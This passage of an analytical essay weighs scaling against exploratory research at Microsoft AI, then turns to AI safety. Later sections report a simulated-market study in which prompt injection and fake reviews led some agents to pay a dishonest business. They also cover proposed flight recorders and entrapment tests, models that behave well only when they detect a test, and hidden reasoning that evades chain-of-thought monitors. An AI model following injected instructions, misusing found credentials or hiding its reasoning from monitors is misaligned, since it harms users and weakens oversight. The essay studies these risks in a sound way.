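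Fara is probably the best project to watch. The lab released Fara-1.5 seven months after Fara-7B, and a third version on the same schedule would arrive around January 2027. If Microsoft AI applied its rule against training on other companies' output to Fara, the researchers would need a different source of training examples, and they would probably also want to start from a Microsoft model. A new version built that way would be good evidence that Microsoft AI had found a use for the lab's agent research.

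## Does a company gain more from larger models or from new research?

Microsoft AI's leaders have a good argument for concentrating on scale. A company can predict fairly accurately how much a language model will improve with more parameters and more training text. Research has also made models far cheaper to train, but nobody can schedule a discovery, and some discoveries mainly help companies that already have a lot of compute.

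### What scaling buys

The predictions come from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many smaller training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, they trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and described the next-token error L as

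L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. A / N^α is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They recovered the data points from a published graph and got

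L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, this gives 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530. The table shows the result each time a company multiplies both the parameters and the tokens by ten.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Predicted error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.530 | – |
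| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.131 | 0.399 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.955 | 0.176 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.878 | 0.077 |

Each row takes 100 times as much compute as the one above, but the improvement shrinks by more than half each time. The last two rows go well beyond the models the formula was based on, so their exact numbers are doubtful. A small drop in average error can still matter a lot, because a model that is slightly more reliable at each step may finish long tasks that it used to fail.

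Developers can predict the performance of a larger model very accurately, but no research manager can forecast an invention that well. Marin, an open research project, predicted in advance the final error of a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. The prediction was accurate to within 0.2% and used 300 times less compute than the training run, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's description of a smaller model in the series.

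But learning how to scale well took research. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded that a company with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, each to about 3.2 times its previous level. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, and with a quarter of the parameters it was also much cheaper to run.

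By the corrected formula, a well-proportioned model could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that the advice holds under variations of the original analysis. Simonyan, now Microsoft AI's chief scientist and one of the leaders Langford criticizes, co-authored Chinchilla. He therefore helped with research that saved about as much compute as Langford hopes to save with latent feedback. But that research was on how to scale an existing design, which is much closer to what Microsoft AI does than to what the New York group did.

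### How quickly the compute bill falls

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much compute it saves, as Microsoft AI does on its ladder. Most estimates of the yearly gain are large, but they vary widely.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed hundreds of published models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error fell about threefold a year, which multiplied efficiency by about 22,000 from 2012 to 2023. Later estimates based on benchmark scores are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly and finds a median gain of about 10 times a year, but individual results range from 2 to 400, and the paper describes this method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each score with the least compute.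 Its median is 16 times a year, and the 60 in its title comes from giving some score levels more weight than others. MIRI is a nonprofit that campaigns against the rapid development of AI.

In February 2026, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed this evidence and put the figure at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study, and reports that compute for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. On those figures, better methods and data contributed roughly as much as more compute.

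Running a finished model has become cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It attributes about a threefold annual drop to better methods, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips.

The highest estimates are doubtful, partly because few companies disclose how much compute they use, and a small model may have learned from the output of a large one whose compute nobody counted. Epoch AI also points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain so large a gain.

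### How much of the gain comes from data

Better data explains part of the progress in pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while six years of better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

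This supports Microsoft AI's emphasis on data, which Langford found far from his own interests. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, reached a similar conclusion, although he thought that new architectures and the Muon optimizer were starting to matter more.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Many improvements, such as ways to keep training stable, mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, which small-model experiments can't detect. Careful filtering may also help small models more than large ones, which have room for lower-quality text. Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same archive of web pages, so this source of progress could run out.

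### Gains that appear only at large scale

The other explanation is that some methods save more compute in larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing well-known improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas it would have been 21.7 times as efficient if their individual savings had multiplied.

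They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modeling before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward, which is roughly what latent feedback adds back to the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of several hundred.

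Their reconstruction of the progress up to 2023 multiplies three factors:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7 from Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and text
- 2.6 from all the other methods they included

Multiplied together, the improvements give a gain of about 3,400 times, or roughly 2.1 times a year, and the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, all the improvements together might give a gain of 20 times. Chips improved by about 32 times over a decade, so someone training tiny models gained less from a decade of research than from buying new hardware.

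The apparent improvement in a company's methods therefore depends heavily on the comparison. If a company trains a larger transformer every year but never has a new idea, its methods will seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, and not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

The table puts the estimates together.

| Source | What got cheaper | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Training to a given benchmark score | 16 (median), 60 (weighted) |
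| Epoch AI | Training to a given ability, all stages | 10 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a given ability | 6 (main method), 10 (direct comparison) |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining to a given error | 3 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model at a given score | 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, rebuilt from experiments | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models | 1.6 |

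Gundlach and colleagues' result depends on extrapolating from transformers with at most 29 million parameters to runs more than 10,000 times larger than any they had tried. Better settings for the LSTMs might also have narrowed the difference. They count mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute, to sevenfold in one and twentyfold in the other. If those studies are right, scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

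*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with the formula

ability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. Suppose research raises A from 100 to 1,000. A lab with T = 10 stays at 10 × 10 = 100, because it can't use even the old methods fully. A company with T = 1,000 goes from 100,000 to a million. But the same paper suggests that companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling at the time. Researchers who were looking for methods that help small models might have found more of them.

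The history is therefore a poor argument for scaling without research. Two ideas produced most of the measured gain, and companies got the full benefit by scaling them up. Small refinements added so little that the history also suggests Langford was right to look for new architectures, although ideas as good as the transformer are very rare.

### What a lab of fifty people can learn from small models

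The New York researchers mostly tested their ideas on models of about a billion parameters. These experiments weren't small by academic standards. Training one such model on 400 billion tokens takes over 2,000 times as much compute as Gundlach and colleagues' largest run, but only about 1/2,900 of what Microsoft AI used for MAI-Base-1.

An experiment at that size can make an idea look good even though it will fail in a large model. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI says this happens often. The experiment can also make a good idea look useless. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving method that Google's Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019. It did little for the small models of the time, which had memory to spare, but became important as models grew.

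Small tests are probably a better guide for some kinds of method than for others. When Gundlach and colleagues compared two older optimizers, the better one's advantage stayed about the same at every model size. If Dion3 is similar, a billion-parameter test is a good guide. Muon has already proved useful in much larger models. Latent feedback is harder to judge from small models because it changes the architecture. In the December test by researchers in Hong Kong and at Yale, the full-bandwidth transformer's lead over a standard model stayed at 0.013 to 0.014 as the models grew, but even the largest model used very little computation per token.

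A lab can train models of several sizes and extrapolate to larger ones, as Marin did. But a forecast error of just 0.2% corresponds to about 11% of the compute under Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, which is as large as many of the gains researchers hope to detect. Comparing two methods on the same data probably cancels some of this error. Small models also tend to fail benchmarks whatever the method. In Marin's experience, scores on the tests that matter most to users stay near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even as the model's predictions steadily improve.

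Small labs have nevertheless produced, or could have produced, many of the methods used in large models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Half would have been possible with eight H100 chips, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Among the innovations that needed substantial resources, however, the compute required doubled every year.

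Fifty people can invent a method and weed out the bad versions, but they usually need a bigger organization to find out whether it works at full size. Josephson similarly notes that large companies can run "small" experiments on hundreds of chips, and so notice effects that an outsider would miss. The move to Microsoft AI could have given the New York researchers the same advantage, if the division had let them test their methods on its series of progressively larger models.

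### How much room there is for better methods

*Headroom for AI development* argues that much better methods must exist. Langford, Foster and Lamb use animals as evidence, since anything a brain can do is clearly possible, and describe three gaps between brains and current models.

The most detailed argument is about learning a language. A person who takes in one token a second, averaged over day and night, needs about 31 years to reach a billion tokens. Large models train on around ten trillion, or 10,000 times as many. The other two gaps are in size and memory. A Portia spider has a brain a million times smaller than a person's but can spend an hour carrying out a plan to catch its prey. A squirrel finds nuts it buried months earlier, despite having since seen the equivalent of billions of tokens of images.

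The essay answers several objections to the language comparison:

- Better text might close the gap. But Microsoft's Phi models used carefully chosen text, and the latest one at the time still needed about ten trillion tokens.
- People also learn from sight and sound. Even if that multiplies a person's data by a thousand, the total is a trillion tokens, and a tenfold gap remains.
- Evolution may have built language into the brain. But the parts of human DNA related to the brain hold only about two billion bits, far less than a large model's parameters.

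The reply about evolution is the weakest. A short program can describe a very good way of learning, so two billion bits could be plenty. This doesn't weaken the essay's main argument, because the research it calls for is meant to find a better way of learning. It does suggest that the search could be very long, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years.

Scaling can't close the language gap by itself. If a transformer had unlimited parameters but read only a billion tokens once, the corrected formula would give an error of 1.817 + 1.064 = 2.88. That is higher than the error of the smallest model in the table above, which has a billion parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens.

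But the comparison covers only data, so it doesn't show that a better method would need less compute. A common rough estimate, from a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is that a computer would need around 10¹⁵ operations a second to match a human brain. At that rate, it would do about 10²⁴ operations in 31 years, or about a billion seconds. Training MAI-Base-1 took about 7 × 10²⁴. A person may therefore learn from far less text while doing almost as much computation. A company that has plenty of text but is short of chips may gain less from a better method than the factor of 10,000 suggests.

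The essay concedes that collecting more data can be a sensible business decision even when it is bad science. It argues that efficient learning matters most where data is scarce, as with robots or a model that adapts to one person. These are real markets, but Microsoft AI was mainly trying to win others in 2026.

### Does "The Bitter Lesson" contradict Langford?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), the essay people usually cite against clever new methods. He argued that researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge into AI systems, but simple methods that can use more compute keep beating these systems. His examples include chess, where programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat programs built around human strategy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the essay influential and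 uses it to explain why AI companies spend so much on compute.

Both essays use speech recognition as an example. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as parts of sounds, each of which produces a short stretch of audio with some probability. Sutton cites the success of these models in the 1970s, when they beat systems that relied on experts' knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, because they were statistical and used more computation. Langford, Foster and Lamb focus on the decades afterward, when researchers held on to these models until deep learning overtook them.

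Both accounts are correct because they describe different periods. A general method beat hand-built knowledge and became the standard, until a more general method beat it. The change was gradual. Around 2010, researchers at Microsoft, Google, IBM and the University of Toronto put neural networks inside existing hidden Markov systems, and other designs replaced the whole system later. Microsoft's researchers were among the first to make this combination work for large vocabularies, so exploratory research had helped the company before.

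Sutton argued against building in human knowledge, and the New York projects build in little of it. Dion3 has no built-in knowledge of language, and latent feedback lets the model select what to carry forward. The transformer came from a search for a new architecture, and it succeeded largely because it could use so much compute. If anything, choosing training text by hand is closer to what Sutton warned about. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models were a good example of his lesson, because they learn from what people have written instead of from their own experience.

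The arguments for larger models and for new research still conflict somewhat over what a company should do next. If compute keeps getting cheaper, a modest improvement may soon help less than waiting for more chips, and a researcher can waste years on a method that stops helping as models grow. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" therefore suggests judging the New York group's ideas strictly, by whether their advantage holds or grows with more compute. Microsoft AI built its ladder to measure that, so someone who agreed with the essay would have wanted to test the group's ideas there.

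### What a saving is worth

A large budget makes research more valuable. A method that saves 10% of the compute costs the same to invent whatever the size of the model, but it saves 10,000 times as much compute on the table's 100-billion-parameter model as on the billion-parameter one. Scaling becomes less worthwhile, because doubling the compute lowers the smaller model's error by about 0.083, while doing the same for the larger model lowers its error by 0.016 and costs 10,000 times as much.

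One company's spending is a more useful guide than the industry's total investment, which Langford uses to make his case. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $40 billion a year. At that rate, a 1% saving is worth about $400 million a year. A lab of fifty researchers would cost $250 million if each cost $5 million in pay and compute. Microsoft AI's spending isn't public, but the division could find latent feedback worth a proper test even if it expected to save much less than half its costs.

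Using compute for research leaves less for the next model. If a company sets aside 5% for exploration, its methods need to improve by an average of about 5% for it to break even on that model. It would be enough for one project in ten to make training 1.5 times as efficient, even if the other nine produced nothing. Later models would benefit too. It is hard to know whether the success rate is one in ten or one in a thousand, and no published study measures it.

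A company can also rely on other groups' exploratory research. Microsoft AI took one of its attention designs from Google, Muon came from independent researchers, and ByteDance has published Recycler, which anyone can copy. This approach costs little as long as competitors keep publishing, but the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers to protect its lead. A company that has lost its exploratory researchers may also be slower to recognize which new ideas matter.

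### Google, Meta and OpenAI

Other companies have faced the same choice. Researchers at Google invented the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI scaled it up faster and released ChatGPT in 2022. In April 2023, Google merged its two large AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The merger was meant to concentrate Google's people and compute on one family of models, Gemini. The first Gemini models came out that December, and by 2025 Google was again among the leaders.

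This shows that a company can invent the most important method of its time and still fall behind one that scales it. A merger can also work without pushing out exploratory research, since Google DeepMind continued to work on protein structure, mathematics and new model designs. Hassabis's research background may have helped, but Google also had its own chips and an enormous income, so the merger may not deserve most of the credit. Losing exploratory researchers can be expensive. In 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a deal that brought back Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, who had left to start his own company.

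Meta's story is closer to Langford's. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, founded its research lab FAIR in 2013, and FAIR produced the first Llama language model in early 2023. Meta gave later versions to a separate product group. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta held back the largest version, Behemoth, which had about two trillion parameters. That summer Meta formed a superintelligence division under Alexandr Wang, the founder of a data-labeling company. In October it cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR.

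LeCun announced the next month that he was leaving to start a company. He had argued for years that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and he wanted to build systems that predict how the world changes, using hidden representations instead of raw data. Next Latent applies a similar idea to text. Behemoth shows that size alone doesn't guarantee a good model. But it's unclear from Meta's troubles whether LeCun's alternative would have done better, and FAIR's independence from the product group may have been part of the problem.

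Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI in January 2026 is the best comparison for Langford's complaint, because OpenAI's large models were already successful. Tworek had spent almost seven years there and helped lead the work on its reasoning models. He wrote that he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. Reasoning models had been a new method, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that the early ones improved results on some tests as much as using about ten times the training compute would have. So OpenAI, a company known for scaling, had also gained a lot from new research.

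OpenAI still had some of the world's best models ten months after he left. This is weak evidence about how much his departure harmed the company, because research he would have started in 2026 might not have produced results for years.

Three cases can't settle the question. These companies differed in money, chips and leadership, and nobody knows how Google would have done without its merger or Meta with a stronger FAIR. They are also well known, while labs that explored for years and found nothing seldom make the news. Even an unbiased sample of three would be too small. If one exploratory lab in five eventually produced something as valuable as the transformer, three labs chosen at random would include none of the successful ones about half the time.

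## What does the move mean for AI safety research at Microsoft?

Langford doesn't appear to have left Microsoft over safety. In his announcement, he complains that Microsoft AI had no interest in new methods, and he doesn't mention safety. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft AI has stopped any of the lab's safety work. The move still matters for safety because the lab studied how AI agents fail and now belongs to a division that builds and sells them.

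### Making agents reliable

One of the lab's three lines of research in July 2026 was making agents reliable, which Microsoft Research called "Agentic Robustness". This is hard because agents take many steps, and an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Agents also have to withstand attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's request.

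The lab also included the Human-AI eXperiences (HAX) team, which Microsoft Research describes as specialists in AI and human-computer interaction. Amershi, a research manager in the lab, had led earlier work on 18 guidelines for designing AI products, published in 2019. The guidelines include making clear how well a system works and making its mistakes easy to correct. The researchers had 49 design practitioners try them on 20 popular products. Such advice matters more for agents than for the products of 2019, because people need to know what an agent is about to do to stop it in time.

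### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is probably the lab's most detailed study of how agents can fail their users. It simulates a market in which AI agents represent both the customers and the businesses. Earlier studies had mostly looked at one agent doing a task or two agents negotiating.

A customer's agent starts out not knowing which businesses sell what the customer wants, or at what price. The businesses' agents don't know the customer's budget or preferences. A typical purchase goes like this:

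1. The customer's agent searches a catalog, for example for a Mexican restaurant that serves empanadas.
2. It sends messages to some of the businesses, perhaps to ask about free parking.
3. A business's agent replies and may send a formal offer.
4. The customer's agent accepts an offer and pays with simulated money.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter article about the study, reports that each experiment had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. Each customer had a list of items and amenities, and an order satisfied the customer only if it included all of them. The customer's gain was the value of the items minus the price, so a customer who valued a meal at $30 and paid $22 gained $8. The researchers added up these gains to get consumer welfare and compared it with the highest possible total, about 2,200.

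When the software gave the agents the three best matches, the strongest models came close to that maximum. They did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. The table shows how consumer welfare changed as the researchers raised the limit on search results.

| Model | 3 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100–1,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
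| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

This is surprising, because a main attraction of agents is that they can compare far more options than a person would. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked further and exchanged over 110 messages per customer, but its results still got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Microsoft suggests that the models may have had trouble using so much text at once.

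### Manipulation and first offers

The researchers then had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. The milder tactics were fake awards, fake reviews, claims of popularity, and warnings that competitors' food was unsafe. The businesses also tried a basic prompt injection and a more aggressive one that used emergency language and invented scandals about competitors.

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every manipulation attempt. Only the aggressive prompt injection affected Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompt injection led GPT-4o and two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4b, to send every payment to the dishonest business. Fake credentials and popularity claims also worked on the two open models.

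That is a serious weakness, but it varied too much between models to be an unavoidable feature of agents. The strongest of these models date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models would fall for the same tricks.

Nearly all the models also tended to accept the first offer they received. GPT-4o and Qwen3-4b did so every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7% and gpt-oss-20b 80%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as making a better offer. In a real market, businesses would have a strong reason to spend money on answering quickly and little reason to improve their food or lower their prices.

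The size of the advantage is uncertain. These percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests the researchers observed only about 15 choices per model. Gemini took the first offer about 13 times as often as the second, but one more choice of the second would have roughly halved that ratio. The overall pattern is much more convincing because it appeared in models from several companies.

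The market was also simpler than a real one. The agents didn't learn from experience, and customers couldn't leave reviews or ask for refunds, either of which might have punished dishonest businesses. Microsoft concluded that agents should help people make decisions rather than replace them, and that important purchases need oversight. This fits the lab's other work, since Magentic-UI let users approve risky actions and the first Fara stopped before paying for anything.

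### Who is responsible for safety now

HAX was part of AI Frontiers until the transfer, so it probably moved to Microsoft AI too. In its September statement, as EconoTimes reports it, Microsoft promises that the lab's research will continue but doesn't say who will lead the safety work. In July, the lab's page already listed Magentic Marketplace as a past project, but it also linked to a July 2026 article about teaching small models to negotiate, so research on similar questions was still going on.

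The transfer could help this research, because if the lab finds that an agent falls for fake awards, it can now ask colleagues in the same division to train the next model to resist them. Bansal and colleagues didn't test any of Microsoft AI's own models, so those would be an obvious place to start.

But the researchers may also have less freedom to publish unfavorable results. It's easier for them to report that GPT-4o gave all its customers' money to a dishonest restaurant than to report the same about a model their own division is trying to sell. The move could also make collaboration harder. Magentic Marketplace needed economists as well as AI researchers, and Jake Hofman, Brendan Lucier and others who worked on it came from other parts of Microsoft Research.

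The transfer probably doesn't change who approves Microsoft AI's most powerful models. Microsoft first published its rules for these models, the Frontier Governance Framework, in February 2025. Staff first test a model's general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering. If it does well enough, they examine whether it could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether it could act autonomously in dangerous ways. They then rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical.

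Under that version of the framework, staff must reduce a high or critical risk to medium or low before release. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't reduce enough. The framework doesn't require a research lab's approval, so AI Frontiers had no veto over releases.

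These rules mainly cover catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so an agent that overpays for dinner because of a fake review would easily pass. Catching problems like that depends more on ordinary product testing and on whether research like the lab's continues.

### Langford's flight recorders

Langford set out his views on AI safety in the post just before his announcement, which he wrote after visiting RESI, a new AI safety nonprofit started by the computer scientist Adam Kalai. He thinks that companies handle safety incidents largely as they see fit, and that this is probably the wrong balance. One of his examples is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

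His first proposal is a flight recorder for every sufficiently capable AI. It would save everything the model reads and writes in a form nobody could alter. The recording would stay private, like an aircraft's, unless investigators needed it after an incident. AI systems could also announce from time to time where to find their recordings, since it can be hard to tell which AI did something.

Storage wouldn't be a big obstacle for text. At about four bytes per token, a service that handled a trillion tokens a day would need about four terabytes a day. Screenshots would take much more space. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the recordings would include whatever people told the AI about their health, work or families, and would be very attractive to hackers. Anyone running an open model on their own computer could also leave the recorder out.

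Langford's second proposal is to have trusted outsiders test AI systems in data centers the outsiders run. An AI usually runs in a data center while its actions take place on someone's phone or laptop, so testers can run the same model somewhere else and put it in any situation they like. They can also reset it after each test so it learns nothing from the previous one. But a company would have to let its model run on somebody else's computers, where it might be easier to steal.

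He combines these ideas in what he calls a "brainwashed entrapment test". After an incident, investigators would search the recordings for every point where an AI made a bad choice. They would then give another AI the history up to that point, presented as its own, and see what it did next.

Suppose an agent had to update a company's website, found a password in a file, used it to enter a server without permission, and copied the customer database. Investigators could cut off the recording just before the agent copied the database and use it as a test. A model that reads this history fails if it copies the database and passes if it stops and tells somebody. They could build another test from the moment the agent found the password.

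This is a clever way to test for behavior that ordinary tests may miss. A model that would never start breaking into a server might still continue if it is given a history in which it has already begun. The test is also fairly quick, because a model can read a history much faster than it can write one.

Finding all the bad choices might take much longer. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Investigators would probably need other AI systems to review the recordings of that many agents. The tests would also cover only the kinds of failure that had already happened, though a model might learn a more general lesson from them.

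### Could a model recognize the trick?

Langford discusses three objections to his scheme. One is that existing models might fail the test. He replies that companies would find ways to pass if they were liable for harm their AI caused. They could train models on many invented situations of this kind, or remove the training text that leads to bad choices. He also suggests changing the training method to give a model a more unified view of the world, and hints that he and his colleagues have ideas for doing this.

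The second, more serious objection is that a model might notice that it would never have taken the actions in its supposed history, and behave well only because it has realized it is being tested. Langford compares this to realizing that you are dreaming. He considers it progress, because a model that rejects a bad history in some circumstances may learn to do so in others.

That may be too optimistic. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a false history would pass every test but could still do harm in real use, where the actions in its history are its own. Langford suggests rewriting the recorded actions to look like things the model being tested would do, but he says it's an open question whether that would be enough.

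The last objection is that the scheme doesn't deal with the biggest dangers. Langford accepts this. He expects AI to cause severe social and economic disruption and worries about its use in war, but he argues that these problems are no reason to ignore AI that does things its creators didn't intend.

He had described similar fears in *An AI Miracle Malcontent*, a post written after GPT-4's release. He thought AI might take over almost all present-day jobs within a decade or two and that drone warfare could become far deadlier. He doubted that a superintelligence would suddenly take over the world, partly because it might be unable to break strong encryption. This argument isn't very reassuring, because an AI could get around encryption by stealing a password or persuading someone to hand one over.

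### Reasoning that people can't read

Langford's favorite research direction could make AI harder to oversee. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught much more cheating on programming tasks than one with access only to its actions.

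Latent feedback gives a model another place to do this work, because a calculation can continue from token to token without appearing in the text. In a 24-layer model writing a 600-token answer, such a calculation could pass through as many as 14,400 layers (24 × 600). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor for this reason.

So far, feedback has shortened the written reasoning only slightly, but the effect might grow. Wang and colleagues suggest that training the model on its own answers, rather than those of ordinary models, could keep its answers short. A company would have a good reason to try this, since every token costs money. Length is also a poor measure of the danger, because a model could write just as much while making its real decision in the hidden state.

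Visible reasoning is already becoming less useful for monitoring AI systems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that leading models can solve more hard problems without writing out their steps and have more control over what their written reasoning reveals. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, November 2026) finds that the ability to reason silently closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

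So Microsoft AI's approach probably has a similar drawback. If the company improves pretraining by making models bigger, the models will probably get better at silent reasoning too. Latent feedback, by contrast, is designed to add a new channel for such reasoning.

Wang and colleagues propose building monitors that study a model's hidden states directly. Their success with program variables gives some reason for hope, but their classifier only had to tell 0 from 1, and they knew exactly what they were looking for. An intention to deceive could take many forms, and collecting thousands of correctly labeled examples to train a classifier is hard. The UK institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

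Latent feedback would also complicate Langford's flight recorder. The recording would contain the text but not the hidden states, so investigators would need the original model to reconstruct them. Rerunning the model one token at a time would reproduce the states apart from small rounding differences. The three-pass method for rebuilding old conversations would be faster but only approximate. Either way, the company would have to keep every version of the model it had released.

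A company could also turn the feedback off for sensitive tasks, because the full-bandwidth transformer still works as an ordinary one. In the best of the long training runs, doing so lowered the score on GSM8K from 73.1% to 68.1% and on HumanEval from 48.8% to 45.7%. That loss might be acceptable if it makes the model's reasoning easier for people to check. But the company would have to test the model both with and without feedback, since it might behave well only without it.
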